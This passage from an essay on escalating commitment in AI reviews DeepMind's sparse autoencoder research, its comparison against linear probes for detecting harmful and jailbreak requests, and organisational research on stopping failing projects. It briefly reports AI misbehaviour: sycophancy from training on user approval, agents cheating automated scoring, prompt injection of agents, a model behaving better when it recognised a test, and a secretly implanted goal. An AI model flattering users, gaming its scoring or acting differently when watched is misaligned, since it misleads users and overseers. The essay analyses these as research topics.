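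Lieberum and colleagues called the technique immature and listed open problems, including how to measure an SAE's quality and how to apply SAEs to real tasks. The team judged its SAEs mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features, but nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be before it was useful.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, admits to "significant tactical errors" in this period. The team had made SAEs more accurate and shown that they still worked on large models. But in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, it had learned little about whether SAEs could provide the readable account of a model that the team wanted.

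### A test against a cheap method

The team eventually reasoned that if SAEs were going to be useful for ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible. So it looked for a task that other people cared about and that it could describe without mentioning interpretability, and chose detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests with a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusal).

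Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. The competing method was a linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the model's activations with a threshold, like an output unit in Rosenblatt's perceptron. A probe needs labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests, but training it takes very little compute.

A linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, so the team expected it to outperform a probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features on requests like those in the training data. The team was more interested in unfamiliar requests, because a probe may learn a coincidence in the training data that doesn't hold elsewhere. They thought the SAE probe would be less likely to do so.

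The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 examples and kept 1,014 similar ones for checking. Another 3,850 examples came from other collections of requests and used jailbreaks that were not in the training data. To make the task harder, the researchers also put harmful text inside innocent requests, such as a request to count its words or repeat it in capitals. A probe that only detected alarming words would misclassify these requests.

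On the unfamiliar requests, the linear probe scored over 0.999. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe using one SAE feature generally couldn't fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, and it also did well on similar requests, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted that the SAE probe would do better there.

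Smith and colleagues wondered whether their SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so they trained new ones on chat data and trained existing ones further on it. Both approaches helped, but the further training closed only about half the gap.

They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations, to check whether the SAEs were losing relevant information.

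| Linear probe trained on | Training requests | Similar requests | Unfamiliar requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Reconstruction by a Gemma Scope SAE | lower by 0.0009 | lower by 0.0018 | lower by 0.048 |
| Reconstruction by an SAE with extra training on chat | lower by 0.0013 | lower by 0.0024 | lower by 0.039 |

The loss was too small to matter on familiar requests, but with either SAE it was more than 15 times as large on unfamiliar ones. A developer who tested only on familiar requests would have missed most of the loss.

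SAEs did help with one part of the project, finding a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Some of the harmless examples were questions, whereas all the harmful ones were instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences, which probably improved the linear probe too. The final comparison therefore understates how much the SAEs contributed.

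### How much the result showed

Smith and colleagues called their findings disheartening but did not think the findings alone justified a change of direction. They could not tell why the SAEs had underperformed. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might do badly. It was also possible that their SAEs had failed to learn the right concepts, which better training might fix. They suspected a mixture of causes.

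They gave more weight to the overall pattern of results. Other groups had found that SAEs did poorly at steering models and at making them forget dangerous knowledge. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes under difficult conditions, such as scarce data, wrong labels and unfamiliar examples. SAEs sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not produce consistent gains. The researchers had wanted SAEs to succeed, but they recall in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong simple method to compare. Two of them, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also belonged to the DeepMind team, so this study was not fully independent of DeepMind's.

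Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used SAEs in his own work, made the strongest objection. He argued that probes built on a perfect SAE might still be no better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, so the experiment couldn't show that SAEs were bad at finding concepts. He saw it instead as evidence that interpretability doesn't help with this sort of task. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that this experiment was not the only reason he had changed his mind. He thought that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find uses for them.

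Marks is right about what the experiment tested. But whether SAEs in particular or interpretability in general had failed mattered little to the team's decision about what to work on next. Either way, SAEs needed more resources and had still performed worse on a task the team had picked because it expected them to have an advantage.

In its announcement, the team said that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field and that the field had probably over-invested in them. The team added that SAEs were not useless and that it might return to them if someone made progress on their main faults.

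### What made it possible to cut back

The team cut back mainly because it compared SAEs with a linear probe, a test that was easy to run and that SAEs could fail. Reconstruction error could have kept improving for years without anyone having to conclude that SAEs had failed. Lenat never had a comparable test for Cyc.

The team had also found the negative results itself, using its own SAEs, and had tried to fix them first. It could hardly blame the results on hostile or careless outsiders, as it might have if someone else had published them.

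The researchers had other work that needed skills they already had. They planned to study how training changes a model, examine models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering. If they had only been able to build SAEs, deciding to cut back on them would have meant ending their own team.

Finally, no product or revenue depended on SAEs, whereas OpenAI's training on user approval brought people back to ChatGPT. The Google DeepMind team also says it has a lot of autonomy and did not change direction to prove itself useful to Google. This is the team's own account, but nothing in the public record contradicts it.

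Researchers who study de-escalation often find that new leadership helps, but Nanda and several of the people who had built Gemma Scope made this decision themselves. They did have a critic in Rohin Shah, a senior colleague who co-authored both the Gemma Scope paper and the March post. The team thanks him for having been right about many of these points well before the rest of them.

One case can't show which of these conditions was necessary. Cutting back was also easier because the team did not have to throw anything away. Gemma Scope remained available, and other researchers kept using it.

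The reported results of the harmful-intent test came from a single layer of one model, so the team could have run a similar test sooner, before training hundreds of SAEs on other layers and models. Even so, the work in 2024 doesn't look much like escalating commitment. The technique was new, its possible value was large, and the team did not yet have clear evidence of failure, largely because it had not looked for it. Once the team did test for failure, it acted on the results within months.

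### A larger release after the cut

On 19 December 2025, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which covers all five sizes of its Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes it as, to the company's knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first Gemma Scope, and trained more than a trillion parameters.

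Google DeepMind's forum post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that fundamental research on SAEs is still a lower priority for the team, but that the collection should be useful to other researchers. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), similarly reports less enthusiasm for inventing new kinds of SAE and more for using them to investigate strange behaviour in models.

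The new collection also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate the calculation a layer performs instead of reconstructing its activations. Researchers can use transcoders to trace how features in one layer produce features in the next, as Anthropic had done in 2025. The March test did not cover this use. DeepMind reused most of the training methods it had developed for the first collection, which made the new project cheaper.

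But the release weakens the claim that DeepMind withdrew. Training a collection this large took some new research, including a better way to start training SAEs that span several layers. One question McDougall and colleagues hope others will answer is how well SAEs perform against simple methods on practical tasks. After the experience of 2024, one might have expected the team to answer more of that question before making a larger investment. The team had also said in March that the field was over-invested in SAEs, and releasing a bigger and better set would probably not encourage researchers to move to other work.

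The team cut back its own research on improving SAEs, while the company increased its support for other people's use of them. DeepMind meets two parts of the three-part test, since it knew of the defects and invested further, but nobody has shown that the further investment was unjustified. Whether it was depends on what other researchers do with the collection and what else the same computers and staff could have done. DeepMind has not publicly estimated either.

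The strategy the team published shortly before the release fits less well with a return to old habits. Google DeepMind now tells its researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its chain of thought. Researchers exploring out of curiosity aim to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working. If they want to continue without a practical test, they should set a second deadline and not extend it. When Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda in September 2025, he reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

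### The case for continuing

Other groups had good reason to continue, because the negative results mostly concerned tasks where researchers already knew what they were looking for. SAEs seem to be better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. For example, researchers studying why models invent facts found features that respond to people and places the model can recall facts about. Changing these features could make a model invent answers to questions it would otherwise have declined, or decline questions it could have answered.

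Marks sees another use for SAEs, in cases where no labelled data can separate two possible explanations for a model's behaviour. A model might give an answer because it is correct or because the user believes it, and these often coincide in the training data. If an SAE had a separate feature for the user's beliefs, a developer could switch it off to reduce sycophancy, without having to find examples where the user is wrong. Marks and his colleagues had used a similar method to remove the influence of gender on a classifier of people's biographies, but deleting gendered words was later found to work well too.

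Simple methods have caught up with SAEs elsewhere too. In one of Anthropic's experiments, researchers used SAEs to help discover a goal that colleagues had secretly trained into a model. Marks, who worked on it, accepts that searching the training data by meaning also did well. When Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from behaving better because it recognised a test, the best method was to subtract a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. A year earlier, the DeepMind team would have expected SAEs to do better. There are exceptions, such as a study Google DeepMind cites in which SAEs were better at detecting personal information, though not when all the data was in English.

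*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a more basic doubt by testing SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. Three of the four leading kinds of SAE tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. As in the email example, an SAE can reconstruct activations well from the wrong set of concepts. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but this is strong evidence that good reconstruction, the measure the DeepMind team had pursued in 2024, is a poor guide to whether the features are real.

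Critics of DeepMind's new strategy reply that usefulness is also a poor guide. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that competition against simple methods favors whatever wins, which may not be what helps people understand models. One commenter on the strategy pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. The team accepts that part of the field should do research without predictable uses, though its members disagree about how much. But examples like Newton are subject to survivorship bias, so they can't show how long to persist with SAEs.

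The answer also depends on who has to train the SAEs. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, published by outside researchers in May 2026, uses Gemma Scope 2. Because the researchers did not have to train the SAEs themselves, even a modest insight could justify their work. A laboratory deciding whether to train the next trillion parameters would need a much more valuable insight to justify doing so.

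## What the cases share, and what makes organisations stop

In all six cases, people put more resources into a technical approach they knew had a serious defect. One of these approaches became the basis of nearly all AI, while another produced a database that never became able to read text. Continuing despite a known defect can therefore end in either success or failure.

| Case | Who knew, and when | Later investment | Alternative | Reason given for continuing | Who bore the harm | Outcome so far |
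|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Lenat's team: slow entry from 1985, missed forecasts from the mid-1990s | About 1,900 of 2,000 person-years came after 1995 | None in 1994; several improving methods by 2012 | Cyc would soon learn by itself | Mainly its funders and staff | A niche business; no machine that learns by itself |
| Neural networks | Researchers in the field, by the early 1960s; proofs in 1969 | Small grants to scattered groups | Symbolic AI; later, support vector machines | Extra layers might remove the limits | Mainly the researchers and their funders | The basis of nearly all AI |
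| Training on user approval | OpenAI, probably by 2024 and certainly after April 2025 | A renewed push on user signals in December 2025 | More weight on accuracy and long-term satisfaction | Growth in daily use; higher rankings | Some users and their families | GPT-4o withdrawn from ChatGPT; newer models still give in too often |
| Automated scoring | OpenAI, from 2016 | Much more training, with restarts in July, August and October 2026 | Several methods, none proven at the same scale | Better models; improved safeguards | Hugging Face and other organisations | Faster detection, but cheating continues |
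| Agents open to prompt injection | Developers, from about 2022 | Browser agents, then always-on agents | Less access, fixed plans or later release | The risk is manageable | Users, and people whose data agents can reach | Fewer successful attacks in tests; unknown losses in use |
| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | Google DeepMind's team: open problems in 2024, poor results by March 2025 | A larger collection in December 2025 | Linear probes; other research | Other researchers would find them useful | Mainly DeepMind, in time and computing | The team cut back; outsiders use the collection |

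### Which cases were escalation?

Every case meets the first two parts of the three-part test for at least some decisions. The verdicts therefore depend on the third part, whether the prospects and alternatives visible at the time justified continuing.

The clearest example of escalating commitment is Cycorp's entry of general knowledge by hand from about 2012. Cycorp kept many of its records private, and this judgement would be wrong if unpublished tests showed steady progress towards learning from text. But Lenat spent years defending Cyc against people who asked for evidence, so he would presumably have published good results if he had them.

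The small groups that kept working on neural networks after 1969 were not escalating their commitment, because they spent little and could say what they would try next.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI's continued training on user approval was a case of escalating commitment. The company expected the training to bring more growth, and past spending explains very little of its decision to continue. Internal documents showing that managers continued after they had stopped expecting growth would change this conclusion. Either way, the decision to release the April 2025 update was bad for users.

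Automated scoring as a whole isn't escalation either, since no other method has matched it. When OpenAI's leaders resumed testing in July 2026, they did not know what the agents had been doing, so the problem was missing information more than stubbornness. They did know when they restarted their largest run in August, and they had not tested its defences thoroughly enough. Of the decisions about current AI, this one comes closest to escalation. But OpenAI had also made specific repairs, and its new model had not misbehaved when given the opportunity in the company's own tests, so whether the decision was escalation remains unclear.

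The evidence doesn't establish escalation in the release of agents either. Developers have made attacks much less successful in tests, but they haven't published enough about real attacks to show whether the remaining risk was worth taking. Google DeepMind's SAE team de-escalated in March 2025. The company hasn't estimated what it gained or gave up with the December collection, so it is unclear whether the collection was a good investment.

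The only approach firmly judged to be a case of escalation is also the only one that clearly failed, which should make readers a little suspicious. The case against Lenat uses only what he could have seen in 2012, but it would be harder to make if Cyc had later succeeded. The current practices are still developing, and people may judge them differently in ten years. Six hand-picked cases also can't show how common escalation is in AI.

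### Why people continued

Lenat is the only decision-maker in these cases who fits the usual picture of self-justification. He founded the project, staked his reputation on it and never handed it over. But he had also believed in it from the start, so his persistence could reflect optimism rather than a need to defend a mistake.

Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, tried to separate these two explanations. They asked 142 MBA students and middle managers to imagine working for a company that might spend $2.5 million to launch an improved valve for trucks. Some decided whether to launch the valve and took charge of it. Others anonymously estimated its prospects, left the decision to their boss and worked on something else.

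Everyone then learned that the valve had sold badly because of a production problem that nobody could correct. An analyst's report showed that the company would do better to sell the equipment. The researchers excluded 12 people who had not wanted to launch the valve or whose estimates implied they wouldn't have. Of the other 130, 68 (52%) chose to keep the equipment.

People who had made the launch decision were more likely to continue, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for how promising each person still thought the valve was. The researchers concluded that the main cause was early optimism, which distorted how people interpreted the bad news. The experiment can't rule out a smaller effect of responsibility, and even the less involved group had thought hard about the launch.

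This complicates some of the evidence for self-justification. Guenzel found that past costs had less influence on firms after the responsible chief executive left. A successor has no mistake to defend, but may also have less faith in the original plan. In Lenat's case, the public record isn't enough to separate the two causes. The causes call for somewhat different remedies, because a person protecting his reputation needs a way to stop without embarrassment, while a person with outdated beliefs needs someone else to assess the evidence.

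The completion effect may also have influenced Lenat, who described Cyc as essentially done more than 30 years after the project began. By contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the month before its planned release.

Expected revenue explains more of the current cases. User signals brought people back to ChatGPT, automated scoring produced more capable models, and companies expect customers to pay for agents. In all three cases, people outside the company bear part of the harm, so continuing looks more profitable than it would if the company bore all of it. Neither cause explains much about SAEs, which brought in no revenue and did little direct harm.

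Developers of reasoning models and agents can also say that they have no complete substitute for their methods. This is a good reason to keep using a method, but a weaker reason to give it more freedom, because developers can limit an agent to opening one website at a time and still use it. Lenat had no good alternative in 1994 either, but he had one by 2012.

Uncertainty about whether anyone could fix the defect mattered most for neural networks and SAEs. It also matters for automated scoring, because nobody knows whether safeguards can keep up with the models' abilities. Agent developers don't expect a complete fix for prompt injection, so their uncertainty is about how rare successful attacks can become.

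The history of AI may encourage persistence. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, by Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, reports two experiments with a total of 302 innovation managers. Those who had previously dropped a promising project expected to regret dropping another one. This made them more likely to continue with a failing project, but only if they tended to focus on possible gains. AI researchers know that their field once gave up on neural networks too early. This may make some of them slow to give up on other approaches, though nobody appears to have tested this.

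Motives are hardest to judge where a decision has several plausible reasons. OpenAI's August restart could reflect confidence in its repairs, fear of falling behind, or both. Altman's call for "better use" of user signals could have meant safer use or simply more use. DeepMind said its second SAE collection would help other researchers, and outsiders can't tell whether DeepMind also wanted to build on earlier work.

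### How Denver changed course

Most research on how organisations stop projects looks at projects that are bad for the organisation itself, so its lessons apply more directly to Cyc or SAEs than to a company that profits while others bear the harm.

*De-escalating Information Technology Projects* (Montealegre and Keil, 2000) studies a well-known example, the baggage system at Denver International Airport, as it developed. By 1992 the city had realised that it could not leave baggage handling to each airline at an airport twice the size of Manhattan. It hired BAE Automated Systems, a leader in the field, to build a computer-controlled system for the whole site.

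Zulkey's *When commitment to failing projects is perfectly rational* (2023) reports that the airport opened in 1995, a year and a half late and at three times its original budget. Before it opened, the city had stopped relying on the automated system alone. A Denver Post article of August 1994, cited in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses*, reported that Mayor Webb had ordered a "low tech" backup.

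Montealegre and Keil divide Denver's change of course into four phases. People recognise that there is a problem, re-examine what they have been doing, look for an alternative, and carry out an exit strategy. The backup gave the city an alternative to waiting for the original system to work.

Google DeepMind's move away from SAEs fits this sequence fairly well. The team noticed that it had learned less than it hoped, tested SAEs against a simpler method, identified other work and then announced the change. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI recognised a problem when its agents caused an outage, but it resumed testing without properly re-examining what the agents had been doing.

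Montealegre and Keil developed their model from the Denver case alone, so that case can't also be used to test it. An airport that can't open is also an unusually obvious failure. A chatbot that flatters its users continues to work and make money, so its developer can more easily put off recognising the problem.

### Making failure easier to admit

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways to make people respond to bad news about a losing project. Three worked best: making a bad outcome less threatening, setting minimum targets that would trigger a change of policy if missed, and judging people by how they made a decision instead of how it turned out.

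Later research has weakened the case for judging people by how they made a decision. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in the online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021. They followed the original closely, found no effect of how people were held accountable, and tried again with a stronger version. The replication did not test the other two techniques, and FORRT records it as failed.

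Making failure less threatening is a sensible idea, but the evidence for it is limited. In a test at a working organisation, Dunegan found no support for the idea that lowering the risk of project failure reduces escalation. Protecting people who admit that a project has failed is a slightly different approach. Biyalogorsky and colleagues recount that a former chief executive of Eastman Kodak tried to do this by praising a team for "the world's fastest failure" after it rightly dropped its product.

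DeepMind's SAE researchers had other projects to move to, so they could admit disappointing results without putting themselves out of work. Cycorp had no other project of similar importance, and if it had abandoned Cyc, Lenat would have had to give up his life's main ambition.

### Stopping rules set in advance

A stopping rule specifies in advance what result will end a project. Such a rule might have saved California a lot of money on its child support system, which began with a $75.5 million contract. By 1995 the estimated cost had reached $260 million, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. A rule to stop if the estimate doubled would have ended the project about two years before the state did.

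The rule has to allow for some bad luck. Suppose a sound project has a 70% chance of meeting each annual milestone, and a hopeless one has a 10% chance. Stopping after a single miss would end 90% of hopeless projects in the first year, but also 30% of sound ones. Stopping after two misses in a row would end 81% of hopeless projects within two years and only 9% of sound ones, but the organisation would fund most of the hopeless projects for another year.

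Who writes the stopping rule also matters. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested five decision aids on senior executives who had to decide whether to continue with a failing product. Between 45% and 100% continued, depending on the condition, although all 20 academic experts given the same financial information chose to stop. Letting executives set their own rule at launch helped little. Committing them to a predetermined rule worked better, but no aid completely removed the bias towards continuing.

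Lenat's threshold of 10 million facts could have served as a stopping rule for Cyc, but he had set it himself and was free to raise it. Google DeepMind now tells researchers to set deadlines for exploratory work and not extend them. This is better than having none, but researchers who choose their own deadlines may choose generous ones.

Many companies build stopping rules into a series of reviews, or gates, which a project must pass to get its next round of funding. *Stage-Gate Escalation* describes how this went wrong at the phone maker Sony Ericsson. Early in a project, there was too little information to refute the case for it. More information came later, but by then managers were focused on finishing and had less incentive to update their forecasts. When they did lower a forecast, the organisation gave the project more attention, which seemed to make cancellation less likely. Data from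 a second company showed the same three patterns.

Another common suggestion is to let funding lapse unless somebody renews it. In *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, Feldman and Wong (2018) found a possible drawback. They asked people about a half-finished radar-scrambling project after a rival had launched a better product. Some read that the project would close unless they acted to fund it, and others read that it would continue unless they acted to stop it.

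In the first of four experiments, 82 students rated their willingness to continue from 0 to 100. The average was 57 when continuing required action and 40 when stopping required action. Across all four experiments, the difference was fairly small, at 0.37 standard deviations. People who have just heard bad news seem to want to act, and renewing a budget is a way to act. Funding that lapses automatically still helps end projects that nobody is paying attention to, but a manager who has to decide may be more eager to renew.

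Agent developers don't appear to have published an attack success rate at which they would withdraw a feature. The research suggests that someone outside the product team should set any such threshold, ideally before the team sees the next test results.

### Having somebody else decide

Banks regularly have to decide whether to admit that a loan has gone bad. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks over nine years. The departure of senior managers predicted that a bank would set aside more money for expected losses and write off more bad loans. Setting aside more money and writing off more loans did not predict departures, so the link probably doesn't exist only because banks dismissed managers after admitting losses.

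New managers may acknowledge bad loans because they can blame early losses on their predecessors and take credit for any recovery, rather than because they judge loans more accurately. Sarkar's *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* studies Indian banks whose chief executives left because they had reached retirement age, so the banks' condition can't explain the departures. The new chief executives also set aside more for bad loans, and they reduced lending. Share prices then fell, perhaps because investors had learned of hidden problems or thought the successors were being too cautious.

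The same pattern appears in project reviews. *Escalation of commitment in NPD and cost saving IT projects* (2019) examined records of 820 projects over four and a half years and found that projects were more likely to pass a review gate if the same manager had approved them at the previous one. The manager's better knowledge of the project could explain some of this, but the result fits the theory that people tend to confirm their own decisions. Larger investments were also more likely to be approved again after their first approval.

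Tests that change who decides give this practice moderate support. Boulding and colleagues found that a new decision-maker reduced commitment slightly more than a predetermined rule did. Dunegan found conditional support for separating the first decision from later ones. A 2022 replication and extension of Staw's original experiment tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation and had mixed results.

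A new decision-maker may not help if they already share the old optimism. In the valve experiment, people who had only given estimates could still be too hopeful two years later. If beliefs are the problem, the new decision-maker should look at the current evidence before reading the original plan or talking to its supporters.

An organisation can also lose knowledge when it replaces people. Drexler and Schoar, in *Do Relationships Matter?*, found that when loan officers went on leave, their borrowers were less likely to get new loans and more likely to miss payments or default. These effects were smaller when the bank expected the absence. An AI company that removed everyone who understood a training run would probably make the run more dangerous. It could instead keep those people as advisers and have someone else decide whether to stop the run.

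Lenat led Cycorp until he died. DeepMind's SAE researchers stopped without a change of leader, so a new decision-maker is not essential. Since July 2026 OpenAI has had clearer rules about who can stop a training run, but the decision to restart one is at least as important. People whose launch depends on the run should not decide alone whether to restart it.

### Comparing with a cheap baseline

Comparing an expensive approach with a simple baseline that it ought to beat shows decision-makers specifically what they would lose by stopping. DeepMind had such a comparison for SAEs within months, using a linear probe, whereas Cyc went decades without a public one.

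More information doesn't always reduce commitment. Boulding and colleagues found that better information did little to reduce executives' commitment to a failing product. *Information load in escalation situations* reports that after bad news, additional information reduced escalation up to a point, then increased it. An optimist can find more favourable details in a large report, which may be why a single comparison agreed in advance can be more useful.

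The comparison also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's April 2025 update did well in tests of popularity with users, but would have done much worse in a test of sycophancy.

Even a comparison with a fair baseline can lead an organisation to end a good project too soon. In the 1990s, support vector machines matched the best neural networks at reading digits and were easier to train. That was a good reason for a bank to buy the simpler system, but not for every researcher to stop working on neural networks, because a baseline is a better guide to which method to use now than to which will be better in twenty years.

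### Outside review

Behrens and Ernst (2014), in *What Keeps Managers Away from a Losing Course of Action?*, gave 137 research and development managers a failing project to review. Managers were less likely to continue funding it when they had a consultant's advice or a visual decision aid, and least likely when they had both. The advice and the aid were more effective before the product had gone on sale, which is a reason to bring in outsiders early.

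Reviewers can do little without access, and if they find a fault but don't check the repair, the company is left to judge its own work. Vaughan Pratt had one short session with Cyc and never got to ask his prepared questions. METR and Redwood Research saw much more of OpenAI's systems in 2026 and found weaknesses that the company had missed, but they had not verified all the repairs when training resumed.

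Independence can also be partial. Two members of DeepMind's SAE team helped with another group's tests of the same method.

Reviewers also need some influence over the decision. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the April 2025 update, and its researchers helped break published defences against prompt injection in the month it launched its Atlas browser. In both cases, people inside the company had useful warnings before or around the time of the launch, but no rule required the company to deal with them before launching.

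## What changes when the field moves fast

Most research on escalating commitment is about projects that took years, such as waterways, airports and large software systems. AI developers often replace a model within months. This makes some kinds of escalation less likely, but gives developers new reasons to continue with a defective approach.

### Defects that disappear with the next model

A known flaw is weaker evidence against an approach if the next model may well fix it. In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, then applies it to a new grid. At least two people had solved each puzzle, but publicly available AI systems scored below 10%. Those scores suggested that language models were bad at working out unfamiliar rules, but in February 2026 Google's Gemini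 3.1 Pro scored 77%. Practice on similar puzzles may explain some of the gain, but a developer who had given up on language models because of this defect would have made a serious mistake.

Prompt injection has lasted longer than the failures on the puzzles, and developers still can't rule it out four years after Willison named it. The puzzles exposed a lack of ability, which most work on improving a model addresses. Prompt injection comes from the way a language model receives its input, and reward hacking comes from the way developers score its work. A more capable model can still have both faults, and may be better at finding gaps in the scoring. People who expect the next model to fix a defect should be able to say what will be different about it.

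Suppose a defect costs 10 in each generation of models, and switching to an approach without the defect costs 30. Each new generation has a chance *q* of fixing it. The developer pays 10 now, another 10 if the next generation fails to fix the defect, and so on, so the expected cost of waiting for a fix is

10 + 10(1 − *q*) + 10(1 − *q*)² + … = 10/*q*

If *q* is 50%, waiting costs 20 on average and is better than switching. If *q* is 20%, it costs 50 and is worse.

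The harm may also grow, because more people use each new model or because the model can do more damage. If it grows by half each generation, the expected cost is

10/(1 − 1.5(1 − *q*))

as long as *q* is above one in three. Below that, the harm grows faster than the chance of avoiding a fix shrinks, and the expected cost has no limit.

| Chance that each generation fixes the defect | Cost of waiting if the harm stays at 10 | Cost of waiting if the harm grows by half |
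|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 20% | 50 | No limit |

With growing harm and even odds of a fix, waiting as long as it takes has an expected loss of 40, compared with 30 for switching immediately. Waiting one generation and then switching if the defect remains is better than either. Its expected loss is 25, which is 10 from waiting plus an even chance of losing 30 by switching. Waiting a second generation would bring no further gain, because losing 15 from waiting plus the same even chance of losing 30 comes to 30, the same as switching at that point. The best plan in this case is to wait with a deadline of one generation.

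A real developer doesn't know *q*. Suppose every value seems equally plausible at first, as in the earlier example of a searcher with an unknown success rate. The chance that the next generation fixes the defect is then 1/2 at the start, 1/3 after one failure and 1/4 after two. Even if the harm stays at 10, waiting another generation is worthwhile only if that chance is above 1/3. The developer should wait one generation, could reasonably wait a second, and should switch if the defect still remains.

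When new models arrive quickly, it is more reasonable to wait a short time for one that might fix a known defect, and developers soon find out whether it does. Lenat's forecasts for Cyc took up to ten years to prove wrong, whereas a forecast about the next model may prove wrong within months. Escalation becomes less likely if developers keep count of these failed forecasts, but they can go on waiting indefinitely if they treat each new model as a fresh start.

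The example also assumes that the developer bears all the harm. If others bear most of it, waiting costs the developer much less.

### Short-lived models and long-lived chips

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of language models' capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. The Decoder article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

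When models lose their lead this quickly, a company has less reason to defend any one of them. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was costly for OpenAI, but the company could expect to have another model ready soon.

A model can stay in use after better ones are released. GPT-4o was still in ChatGPT more than a year and a half after its launch. Training methods, such as learning from user approval, can stay in use even longer than the models they produce. If a company replaces its model every few months but keeps the same training pipeline, each new model may have the same defect.

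Successful methods are also hard to drop. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Among models that don't reason at length, it has risen by only 6 points a year. Much of the training of reasoning models relies on automated scoring. The gap suggests that a company would quickly fall behind if it gave up this training while its competitors kept it, though it isn't a clean measure of the loss, because developers have concentrated on reasoning models.

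Computer chips take longer to replace than models. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks were at a disadvantage for decades because training them requires multiplying large grids of numbers, which ordinary processors do slowly. Then researchers found that graphics chips made for video games did this well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

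Neural networks are now the winners, and chip designers build for them. Hooker's example of a loser is the capsule network, which its inventors designed to correct known defects in the usual image-recognition networks, such as their difficulty with rotated objects. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips specialised for neural networks, because its unusual operations didn't suit them. A remedy can look worse than it is because the hardware suits the design that has the defect.

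Hooker estimated that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, and reported that specialised hardware pays off only if it is used for more than three years. In three years, about 22 models could lead Epoch AI's index in turn, at seven weeks each. Because of the cost and the long payback period, chip designers prefer to support methods that already make money. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to generative AI. It warns that chips designed for transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word.

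Nobody knows whether these alternatives would have done better on hardware that suited them, and Hooker admits that such questions are hard to answer. But the money that depends on current designs has grown. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77% from the year before. Not all of that is for AI chips, and OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of commitments is spread over several years.

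This spending ties companies to large neural networks much more than to the defective practices described earlier. The same chips can train a chatbot with or without users' thumbs-up ratings, and can run an agent whether it starts logged in to websites or logged out of all of them. A company therefore can't reasonably cite its hardware as a reason to keep using those ratings or starting agents logged in. Prompt injection is a possible exception, because a complete fix might need a different kind of model, which might run badly on today's chips.

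Long contracts can make it sensible for a company to continue with something it would not start today. Suppose a company has agreed to pay 100 for computing, would owe 60 if it cancelled, and now expects the computing to earn only 50. It should continue, because continuing loses 50 and cancelling loses 60. The cancellation fee is effectively a sunk cost, even though the company has not paid it. Continuing in this case is lock-in rather than escalation. But large bills also give a company a strong reason to favour whatever brings in revenue soon, including a chatbot that pleases its users too much.

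So short-lived models make it easier to abandon a product, while long-lived pipelines and contracts make it harder to abandon the method behind it.

### The cost of pausing alone

A developer that pauses to repair a defect may lose business to one that doesn't. Suppose a repair is worth 6 to each of two developers, and a developer that pauses alone loses business worth 10 to the other. If both pause, each gains 6. If only one pauses, it ends up 4 worse off and its competitor ends up 10 better off. Each therefore does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so without an agreement neither makes the repair. If a developer that paused alone lost business worth only 4, each would do better by pausing, even without an agreement.

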